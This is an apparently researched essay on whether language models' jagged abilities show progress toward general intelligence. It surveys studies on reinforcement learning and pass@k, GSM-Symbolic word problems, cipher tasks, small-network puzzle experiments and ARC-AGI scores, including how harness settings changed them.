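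Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) show in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* how small the change from reinforcement learning can be. It had raised a small model's success on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They had the base model write the solutions again, but inserted the trained model's preferred next word wherever it differed from the base model's, which was about 4% of the time. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%. Inserting the base model's own preferred word at the points of disagreement helped much less, so the training had taught something about which word to choose there.

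Two papers from 2026 agree with Yue and colleagues, at least about short training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training the newer model Qwen3-14B raised its single-attempt success rate by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 grade-school problems that a model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 attempts. The same paper found signs that much longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

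The disagreement is partly about which measure to use. Dragoi and colleagues argue that pass@k at large k rewards luck and variety, and propose counting the problems that a model gets right in at least a given share of its attempts. On five kinds of mathematics problem, the base model got only 1.1% right at least 80% of the time. Training raised this to between 12% and 23%, depending on the algorithm. By this measure, training greatly extended what the model could do.

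In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection. Suppose a problem takes five steps and a model gets each of them right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about 0.24% of the time (0.3^5). If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model will solve the whole problem 17% of the time. They call this a new ability, since the untrained model would practically never have solved the problem. In their experiments, models were trained only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems. Their success on chains of two to five operations then correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

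Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails all 128 attempts. But a model with a 0.24% chance of success per attempt would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 27% of the time, and would solve it about 24 times in 10,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues could agree with Wang and colleagues on all of these numbers and still disagree about whether the untrained model had the ability.

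Some replies describe problems that the base model seems unable to solve at all. According to *ProRL*, prolonged training can uncover strategies that base models do not reach even when sampled many times. *KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after three rounds of training, scored higher with the best of two attempts than its base model did with the best of sixteen. Sixteen attempts is not many, though, since the base models tested by Yue and colleagues often overtook the trained ones only after many more.

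Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, gave models a search tool and 64 attempts at each question. Some questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. Training raised the number solved at least once from 77 to 81 out of 100, with five questions gained and one lost. On mathematics problems without the tool, the trained model gained three and lost three, which shows how much such counts can move by chance. A second set of search questions also had five gains and one loss, making ten gains and two losses across the two sets. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this favorable would occur about 2% of the time, so the effect is probably real but small.

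Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* why ordinary reinforcement learning has difficulty with problems that a model never solves. The training compares attempts at the same problem, so if all of them fail, there is nothing to reinforce. They had a teacher model write solutions to about 20 problems near the edge of what the student model could do, trained the student on those solutions, and only then used reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models', compared with half a point below with reinforcement learning alone. I don't think this refutes Yue and colleagues, because they had already found that learning from a stronger model's solutions extends what a model can solve.

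The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate unresolved. The results so far suggest that short training on self-contained mathematics mostly helps models solve more reliably the problems they could already sometimes solve, and that longer training, tools or a teacher can help them solve new ones. Most of these experiments used models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, so they are only indirect evidence about the leading models.

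### Answers that a model never gives

A model can fail at a problem hundreds of times and still have what it needs to solve it. This is consistent with Gwern's maxim, and in *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) found cases of it even after 1,000 attempts. They asked three open models roughly 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a certain book or which company makes a certain product, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that estimates whether a proposed answer is right from the model's internal activity as it processes the question and answer. They trained the probe on a separate set of questions, so it could not have learned these answers itself.

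For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the list of candidates. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. The share fell to 7.2% when the researchers counted only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also a BMW engine, and the model Gemma 2 gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" about 1%. In 1,000 samples, it never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses". The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the BMW ones.

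When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among the sampled answers, accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%, while a perfect chooser would have reached 44.3%. Ranking the right answer first is easier than producing it. With ten wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the right answer first one time in eleven, so the finding is strongest for questions on which the model gave many different wrong answers.

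Gekhman and colleagues compare the effect to having a word on the tip of one's tongue. They also cite the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance, which proponents of the proximity argument rely on when they treat failures as lapses. But people usually find the word after a while, whereas these models failed to produce the answer in 1,000 tries. If competence can be this hard to bring out, its existence is little evidence of how soon it will be useful.

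### When a rare success counts as an ability

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an idea from the philosophy of human abilities. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". Solving a problem 2% of the time does not meet this standard. However, the model might not have been "trying" when it failed, meaning that the conditions did not bring the ability out.

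Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the mathematical function at its core, which scores possible next words. They treat the prompt and the method of choosing among those words as background conditions, so a tester can vary them and see whether success becomes reliable. A better prompt was enough to make PaLM reliable on the puzzles about lying. Zhang and colleagues' base model did not become reliable on AIME, since starting with "Alright" only raised its score from 10% to 13%. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct reached 56% with 250 attempts and unit tests to pick the winner. Harding and Sharadin distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it, and the 56% measures what a user who has the tests can do with the model.

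The test must limit what the tester may change, since a prompt that contained the answer would make almost any model reliable. The words that Zhang and colleagues inserted came from a model that had already learned the task. The base model solved 18% of the problems with that help, but this does not show that it could have done so alone. The hidden facts fail the test for a similar reason. Gemma 2 contains information about the bus that a separate program can use, but the model cannot reliably answer the question itself.

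A claim about ability also needs suitable test questions and a suitable standard of success. Harding and Sharadin imagine testing whether a man called Kevin can tell Ming vases from forgeries. If all the test vases come from another dynasty, his score is evidence of that ability only to the extent that vases from the two dynasties are alike. Pythia's 57% has a similar weakness, because attempts were judged by whether the final answer matched, while the ability of interest is solving the problem.

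Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) proved in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* that a limited number of tests can give a good estimate of a model's average success, but cannot in general establish that it follows a rule such as addition without exception. Even a model with a perfect score may make errors on problems that nobody tried. Sampling can therefore show that a model knows a fact more easily than it can show that the model follows a rule, and general intelligence is more like a rule in this respect.

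Some critics would give the successes no weight at all. Rushing (2024), in *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias*, says that several well-known criticisms of language models rely on the rule that behaviour is no evidence of a cognitive ability unless there is a theoretical reason to expect that ability. One such reason would be that the system's words are connected to things in the world. The rule is meant to guard against people's habit of seeing minds everywhere, but Rushing argues that it has an absurd consequence. Suppose that success would be good evidence of the ability in a system with the right theoretical feature, and that nobody knows whether this system has that feature. Under the rule, success must still leave the overall probability of the ability unchanged. Roughly speaking, this requires success to make the feature less likely, so failing the test would be evidence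 that the system has the feature.

Without such a rule, the strength of a success as evidence depends on how much more likely it is with the ability than without it. One right answer in ten tries at a four-option question is almost no evidence of ability, because a guesser gets one almost as often as an expert. One program in 250 that passes a thorough set of tests is strong evidence that the model can produce such programs, because a program would almost never pass by chance. It is weaker evidence of reasoning, since the model may have seen a similar program in training.

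The proximity argument is therefore strongest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, because people can use a rare success at once and training can make successes more frequent. It has much less support on tasks without such a check, such as working out what a user wanted, which is one of GPT-6.2 Astra's weak points. Supporters of the different-kind argument have good reason to ask how many attempts an impressive result took. But the evidence gives little support to their main claim, that the successes come from some other mechanism, because researchers who read the rare solutions of Llama and of Yue and colleagues' base models found most of the reasoning sound.

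## Word problems and puzzles: failures that follow the training data

The main evidence for the different-kind argument comes from pairs of problems that need the same reasoning. If a model solves only the problem that looks more like its training text, something other than reasoning probably contributed to its success. Researchers have made such pairs from school arithmetic, ciphers and sliding puzzles.

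### The small kiwis

GSM8K is a public set of more than 8,000 school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. The best models of 2024 solved about 95% of them, but the problems could have been in their training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) checked for this by turning 100 of the problems into templates and filling in each template 50 times with new names and numbers. The team, mostly from Apple, tested 25 models and showed each one eight worked examples before every question.

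Changing the names and numbers made little difference to the best models. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, scored 95% on the original 100 problems and 94.9% on the new versions. Some smaller models dropped further, such as Google's Gemma 2 9B, which fell from 87% to 79.1%.

The large drops came when the researchers added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't change the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and double Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

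| Model | Correct with new names and numbers | Correct with an irrelevant clause as well |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

The best of these, o1-preview, was an early reasoning model, meaning OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem at length before answering. It still made the same sort of error. One problem asked what Liam should pay now for some school supplies and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291. Even seeing eight worked solutions to the same problem without the extra clause did not help several models, although it helped some weaker models a lot.

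Mirzadeh and colleagues inferred that language models copy reasoning steps from their training data rather than reason logically. School problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so a model that copies their solutions will include the five small kiwis in its calculation.

### Whether the extra clauses were really irrelevant

The smaller effect, from new names and numbers, now looks doubtful. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the smaller models with a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty. Only eight showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, which makes the arithmetic harder, and accounting for this removed the effect in four of the eight. The team found no better explanation than patterns learned from training data for only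 two models. They did not retest the effect of irrelevant clauses.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test of GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 on word problems with added clauses. Apple had not released its altered problems, so Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from 2026, wrote 945 new ones. Accuracy on these fell about as much as in Apple's study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then classed only 117 of the 945 added clauses as truly irrelevant. On those 117 problems, the three models did at most two percentage points worse than on problems with no added clause.

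According to the post, the models act on a detail because people seldom mention one for no reason. Some of the rejected clauses support this. In one, a review had found that three of a basketball player's shots were worth two points rather than three, which could well change his total.

The result for GPT-4o is the most informative because the post used the version that was current when Apple's paper came out, so better training cannot explain why the drop disappeared. At least part of the original drop probably came from unclear questions. But the filter may have been too strict. GPT-5.5 also rejected a clause about last month's sale price, which few people would apply to a purchase today and which resembles the clause that misled o1-preview. If language models tend to misread the same clauses, using one to remove doubtful cases will also remove some real failures.

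Neither study gave the altered problems to people, so there is no human score to compare with. Children do make errors like the one about the kiwis. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most calculated an answer from the two numbers. They too had learned from school problems, where the numbers given are meant to be used.

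### Answers that look like ordinary text

Predicting where a model will fail is more impressive than finding failures afterwards. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) made such predictions from what language models learn to do, which is mainly to predict the next word of internet text. If that training still shapes a model on other tasks, the model should do better on common tasks than on rare ones, and better when the right answer is likely text. This should hold even for tasks where probability is irrelevant, such as decoding a cipher.

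A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common on the internet as a shift of 12, but no easier to decode. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 correctly decoded the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." With a shift of 12, it instead produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but got the wrong answer when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

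| GPT-4's task | Condition that favours it | Condition that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 51% (likely sentence) | 13% (unlikely sequence of words) |
| Reverse a list of words | 97% (likely sentence) | 53% (unlikely sequence of words) |
| Translate into Pig Latin | 42% (most common rules) | 23% (rare rules) |

These results are harder to dismiss than those from the kiwi problem because the instructions are unambiguous. They also measure the effect in a model whose training data is too large for anyone to read.

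The same researchers later tested o1-preview on some of the tasks. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model decoded 92% of the most probable sentences and 47% of the least probable. Its worst result was nearly as good as GPT-4's best. But its accuracy still fell by 45 percentage points between the most and least probable sentences, compared with 38 for GPT-4.

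The difference between common and rare tasks, however, had almost disappeared. o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, and from the first letters 100% of the time. A difference returned when the researchers made the tasks harder, for example by asking it to sort words that all began with "i" into reverse alphabetical order. For some tasks, o1-preview also wrote far more hidden reasoning on the rare version than on the common one, even when it got just as many right.

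From their results with GPT-4, McCoy and colleagues concluded that we should treat language models as "a distinct type of system". That fits the evidence, but it does not rule out general intelligence, as their own comparisons with people show. They liken the traces of next-word prediction to the lower back pain people get because their ancestors walked on four legs, and to a taste for fatty food that was useful when such food was scarce. Human minds also show traces of their origins and are still general. Coverage, the number of tasks a system can do, depends on how much these traces impair performance, and on rare tasks they impaired o1-preview less than GPT-4.

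Writing out steps helped GPT-3 and PaLM, and much of the remaining weakness may be in answers that models give without them. *Counting on Thinking* (2026) notes that language models have struggled to count letters, such as the r's in "strawberry", when they answer directly.

### Explaining a concept and using it

A person who can explain what a sonnet is can usually tell whether a given poem is one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether the same is true of seven language models, using 32 concepts. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts by classifying examples, producing new ones or editing existing ones. The "potemkin rate" is the share of these questions that a model gets wrong after defining the concept correctly. The rate was high for every model and in every subject.

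This finding is expected if probability matters as McCoy and colleagues propose, since the web contains many definitions of a well-known concept but no discussion of the particular example the model is given. Teachers do not take a recited definition as proof of understanding either, which is why they set exercises. But a student's definition is a much better guide to how well they will do on the exercises than a model's was in this study.

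Melanie Mitchell cites results like these in arguing that skill at one problem often predicts skill at similar ones in people, but not in AI. In her June 2026 essay in The Yale Review, she uses the kiwi problem as an example and quotes OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever as saying that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". She adds that exams designed for people rely on test-takers not having memorised large parts of the internet.

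Her warning about exams is sound, but the general claim goes further than the evidence. The kiwi results come from 2024 models, and the later retest attributes part of the drop to unclear questions. McCoy and colleagues predicted the cipher results, so those results do not show that a model's skills are unpredictable. They show that predicting performance on one task from another requires knowing how common each task and its answer are, as well as how similar the tasks are. When all the versions are easy everyday questions, as in Kelly and colleagues' exam, the best models of 2026 usually get every one right.

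Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* bases its conclusion about AGI on simple tasks that models from early 2025 failed, including a sliding puzzle and tic-tac-toe. Sotala is certain that the models could learn any of these tasks with practice, but worries that their other training hadn't already enabled them to do such easy ones. This casts doubt on whether this kind of system can handle anything new. According to the podcast version from LessWrong (Curated & Popular), later success on the same tasks would provide "zero evidence" that models can reach AGI, because companies might have fixed only the failures that were published.

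If failing these tasks is evidence against general ability, then passing them is at least weak evidence for it, unless it is certain that the model was trained on them.

### Errors that people would not make

Gary Marcus rejected the comparison with human slips in 2022. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, he explains that the AGI he has in mind combines the strengths of people with those of machines. This is a higher standard than matching what people can do, so a model could fall short of it and still be an AGI in the ordinary sense.

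AI systems make some errors that people don't, and the classic example comes from image recognition. A change too small for people to notice can make an image-classification program label a photograph of a dog as a cat. The natural conclusion is that the program never learned what dogs look like.

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues tested that conclusion in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They altered many photographs in this way, labelled each with the wrong answer the alteration was meant to produce, and trained a new network on the result. To a person, the training photographs looked mislabelled, with dogs marked as cats, for example. Yet the new network classified unaltered photographs correctly far more often than chance. The invisible alterations must therefore contain patterns that distinguish cats from dogs in normal photographs. The original classifier had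 been using those patterns consistently, and they misled it only because someone had tampered with them.

So an error that looks senseless to us can come from a real ability that depends on features we do not see. Bizarre errors therefore don't by themselves show that a system has learned nothing general. But this doesn't support the view that AI works much like human intelligence, because a classifier that relies on patterns invisible to people is clearly doing something different from what people do.

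Nobody can say exactly which features a large language model uses or how often a given task occurred in its training. Researchers avoid this problem with small networks because they make all the training data.

### A network that cannot solve the easiest puzzle

The 15 puzzle is a four-by-four frame with fifteen numbered tiles and one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until the numbers are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) taught a small language model to play the puzzle from scratch.

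Bhatia invented a language with 17 symbols: one for each tile, one for the empty square, and a full stop. Each sentence begins with 16 symbols describing the starting position. Each later symbol names the next tile to move, and the full stop marks a solved puzzle. Bhatia then generated a million random starting positions, had a conventional program solve them all, and trained a network of the type behind ChatGPT on the sentences, so that it chose the next move by predicting the next symbol.

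The trained network solved 99.9% of 3,000 new random positions. In 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the conventional program would have made, in two it found another route, and in two it failed. It cannot have memorised the solutions, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion positions and a million is about 0.00001% of them.

Bhatia then gave the network a puzzle that was one move from being solved. It made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that could not move, which counted as a loss. It lost in the same way when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to produce a full stop. The network gave its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97%.

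This failure comes from the training data. Most random positions take at least 30 moves to solve, and only about one in three million can be solved in 20 or fewer, so a training set of a million positions most likely contains no easy ones.

But every sentence in the network's training data ends with a board one move from completion, followed by the last move and a full stop, and the network gets this ending right almost every time. It fails only when the same board comes at the beginning of a sentence, a failure that tests using only random boards would not have revealed. A person who knew how to play could finish the puzzle however the tiles had got there. The network's skill depends on positions appearing in their usual form, which is close to what proponents of the different-kind argument claim about large models.

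Large models have trouble with sliding puzzles too, although for other reasons. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four of them, including GPT-5-Thinking and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the easier, three-by-three 8 puzzle without letting them run code. Even when the researchers offered only valid moves to choose from, none of the models solved a single puzzle. The models had no special training on the puzzle and had to keep track of a changing board in text. Bhatia's tiny network is much better at a harder version of the puzzle and can do nothing else, so neither success nor failure at sliding puzzles is a good guide to general ability.

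### Information that a network has but does not use

Bhatia attributes the failures to gaps in the training data. In *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, Tsiokos (2026) looked for causes inside the network, using a made-up game in which the right answer is always known.

In each round, the network sees a board with four weights, each of them in one of five slots. The lower layer of the task is to add up the weights in each slot. The upper layer is to forecast the next board. A high total in slot 1 switches a hidden mode on, a low total switches it off, and a middling total leaves it as it was. The mode then sets the odds for the next board's slot-1 total:

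| Hidden mode | Low | Middling | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Tsiokos trained small networks on the forecasts alone, without ever giving them the totals, and then measured several things.

A probe, the kind of simple classifier that Gekhman and colleagues used to find hidden facts, recovered the slot-1 total from the network's internal activity for 97% to 98% of boards. It recovered the totals for the other four slots, which do not affect the forecast, for only 5% to 10% of boards, fewer than before training. The network had learned to represent the part of the lower layer that the forecast depends on.

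The forecasts were excellent on average, with an error of 0.0003 bits or less, compared with 0.0135 bits for a forecaster who sees the current board perfectly but ignores the earlier ones. Tsiokos also built test sequences, some with up to eight middling boards in a row. Eight in a row come up by chance about once in 65,000 times. On the worst of the test sequences, the forecasts were off by about 0.25, measured as half the sum of the differences between the forecast and the correct odds. The two rows of the table above differ by exactly 0.25 by the same measure, so the network did about as badly there as if it had the mode backwards.

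In a later set of networks, Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards for any that the network treated as belonging to the wrong category. There were 58, 328 and 87 such errors in three training runs, nearly all for totals close to the boundary between two categories.

Tsiokos then changed one thing at a time. Some networks had learned to report the totals as a separate output that did not feed into the forecast. They misread 331, 725 and 637 boards. Connecting the output to the forecast cut this to 117, 43 and 39, so these networks had been computing something useful without using it. The format of the totals also mattered. Networks that received the exact totals misread 0, 0 and 2 boards if each possible total had its own input, but 317, 121 and 10 if the totals came as plain numbers.

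The connected networks fit the proximity argument's view of failures as lapses, since they already had the ability and better access to it removed most of the errors. But none of them passed all of Tsiokos's tests for reliable forecasting, and even networks with perfect totals sometimes failed. Further training could also destroy an ability. Tsiokos continued training a network that added up the totals perfectly, using only forecasts. After a single update, it was right on 13, 2 and 11 of 128 boards in the three runs. If anything similar happens in large models, making one ability dependable could damage another.

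### Why a good average can hide this

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, shows with a simple model how high average quality and bad local errors can occur together. Gans, an economist, places all tasks along a line. The AI knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. The true answers wander randomly from one point to the next, so the estimate gets worse with distance. For a task at position x between two known points a and b, the expected squared error is

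(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

This is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two known points. Its average over the whole gap is one sixth of the gap's length.

Gans compares the known points to the pillars of a bridge whose spans are alternately 2 and 8 metres long. The average span is 5 metres, but long spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so someone crossing it experiences an average span of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. The effect is stronger when the points are scattered randomly. The gap a random task falls in is then, on average, twice as long as the average gap, and 74% of tasks fall in gaps of above-average length, although only 37% of gaps are that long. Someone who judges the AI by its average gap will therefore expect half the error that users encounter.

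If the AI learns twice as many points, the gaps and the error both shrink by half on average. The gaps keep the same proportions, however, so a user still spends most of their time in the longer ones. In Gans's model, a very good system and a poor one are therefore equally jagged relative to their own average. This is a problem for both arguments about AGI, because only the absolute size of a system's errors, and not its jaggedness, can show how far it has to go.

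Gans's model is limited as evidence because it assumes roughly what the different-kind argument is meant to prove, that the AI only estimates between known answers and never learns a rule that would cover a whole region. Its warning about averages also applies only to tests that give every gap equal weight. If a test's tasks were drawn at random from real use, they would fall in the long gaps as often as users' tasks do.

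### From small networks to large models

Tsiokos's networks have about 40,000 parameters, and each result comes from only three training runs. Tsiokos leaves open whether larger systems behave the same way. Bhatia's network was trained only on random puzzles, whereas a large model learns from easy and hard examples in many subjects, and companies then train it further to reason. A large model trained on English explanations of the 15 puzzle's rules would probably recognize that a puzzle was already solved.

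Two of the small-network findings have counterparts in larger models. GPT-4's trouble with a shift of 12 resembles the small networks' failure on easy puzzles, because in both cases accuracy depends on how common a case was in training, not on how hard it is. Gekhman and colleagues found facts in Gemma 2 that the model never gave as answers, much as some of Tsiokos's networks computed totals without using them. The evidence that large models are limited to problems their training data covers well is weaker. o1-preview did nearly as well on rare tasks as on common ones, except when the tasks were hard, and models have since helped to solve open problems in mathematics, whose solutions were not in any training data.

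Bhatia could find the weak spot because he knew exactly what was missing from the million training puzzles. Outsiders cannot list what is missing from GPT-6 Astra's training data, so testing a large model for general ability requires problems that are easy for people but that no model can have been trained on.

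## The ARC-AGI puzzles: a test built to tell general intelligence from practised skill

In 2019, François Chollet published a set of puzzles meant to be easy for people and new to every machine. He made them because, as he argued that year in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, AI researchers were measuring skill and mistaking it for intelligence. Skill also depends on built-in knowledge and practice, so a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill with enough training data. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks. If two people who know equally little about a card game practise it for an hour, the one who then plays better is more intelligent by this definition, at least at card games.

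This is why Chollet gives chess programs little credit for intelligence. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can probably learn many other things. A chess program gets its strength from its programmers, and Chollet attributes the intelligence to them.

He also defined how far a test goes beyond the practice for it. Let P be the shortest program that handles all the practice examples perfectly, and T the shortest program that does well enough on the test. The "generalization difficulty" of the test is

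GD = H(T | P) / H(T)

where H(T) is the length of the shortest description of T, and H(T | P) is the length of the shortest program that produces T when it has P to start from. The result is 0 if the practice program already passes the test, and close to 1 if it is almost no help. Chollet did not estimate this number for his own puzzles, but he wanted it to be well above zero for all of them.

Each puzzle in the set, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows about three pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then gets a new first grid and has to draw the second, with every cell correct. In one puzzle, the first grid shows the start of a diagonal line and a red obstacle, and the second shows the line continuing until it hits the obstacle and bounces off. Each puzzle has its own rule, so a solver cannot simply reuse one from another puzzle. The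 only knowledge needed is the kind that some psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist and that shapes have an inside and an outside.

Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. The foundation defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. This definition is based on what a system could learn and how efficiently, while the usual ones are based on what it can already do. A system that did every office job but needed millions of examples to learn each one would not qualify. The foundation's stated aim is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which in practice means finding tasks that people manage without training but AI does not.

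### Three versions in seven years

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of a 2020 competition scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best competition score rose from 33% to 55.5% during 2024. The larger breakthrough came from OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version of the test, language models that do not reason before answering still did poorly on the 2019 puzzles in March 2026.

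ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but used rules with several steps. People need about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 for an older one. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in that year's competition, which limits entrants' computing power, scored 24% at a cost of 20 cents per puzzle. Bigger models scored much higher. GPT-5.2, running inside software from the start-up Poetiq, scored 75% on the public puzzles, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025). By the launch of ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, The Decoder considered both older versions effectively saturated.

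| Date | Test | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1, hidden puzzles | Competition winner | about 20% |
| Late 2024 | ARC-AGI-1, hidden puzzles | Best competition entry | 55.5% |
| November 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles | Competition winner | 24% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's software | 75% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
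| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, hidden games | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% |
| December 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, hidden puzzles | Competition winner | 91.25% |

The foundation thinks that reasoning models could adapt a little to new puzzles, which earlier models could not, but that companies may also have trained on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the older versions, by accident or on purpose. A model can invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the successes. After millions of rounds, very little in the hidden set will be new to it. As evidence of such training, the foundation cites a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt contained grids of plain digits and did not mention ARC or colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", the colours that ARC puzzles use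 for those digits.

Very narrow systems can also do fairly well. ARC Prize gave an award to a network with only 7 million parameters. It cannot hold a conversation, but it scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. Five years earlier, a score of 45% on ARC-AGI-1 would have looked like a sign of general intelligence. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a small fraction of a cent each.

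### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do, what the shapes are or how to win. The foundation wants the games to test four abilities: exploration (pressing keys to see what happens), modelling (working out the rules from the results), goal-setting (deciding what winning probably looks like) and planning (finding a sequence of moves that wins, and changing it when something unexpected happens). Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

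Lucky guesses are no longer much of a worry. The foundation accepted a level only if it estimated that random key presses would solve it at most once in 10,000 tries, although some of the easy opening levels are easier to solve by chance.

The AI earns (h/a)² of the credit for a level, where h is the number of moves a person needs and a is the number the AI needs. Taking twice as many moves as a person earns a quarter of the credit, and taking ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

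This makes the scores easy to misread. A system that finished only the first level of every five-level game, in as many moves as the human standard, would score 6.7%, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% is roughly the score for completing the tutorials. A system that finished every level but took 26% more moves than the human standard would score only 63%.

The human standard is also higher than it sounds. Ten people try each game, and the foundation keeps the game if at least two of them finish it. The number of moves to beat is that of someone near the middle of the group who completed the level, such as the third best of four or five. "Humans can solve 100% of the games" means that somebody solved each one. A person picked at random would not score 100%.

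### One model, two scores

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities were extremely uneven. It had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture and finished a Pokémon game, but it scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that members of the public can complete in minutes. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI attributed the low score to the harness, the software that feeds a model inputs, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

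The Chinese news site Ifeng (2026) explains the complaint in *Two OpenAI Improvements Raise GPT-5.6 Sol's ARC-AGI-3 Score by 188%*. The foundation's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work the game out again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, which are easier, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote a sixth as much text.

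Five weeks later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported the new model's results with two harnesses. The standard harness carried forward only the notes Astra wrote. The other, which the foundation calls a provider adapter, kept Astra's reasoning from one request to the next and compressed long histories.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter that keeps the reasoning |
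|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

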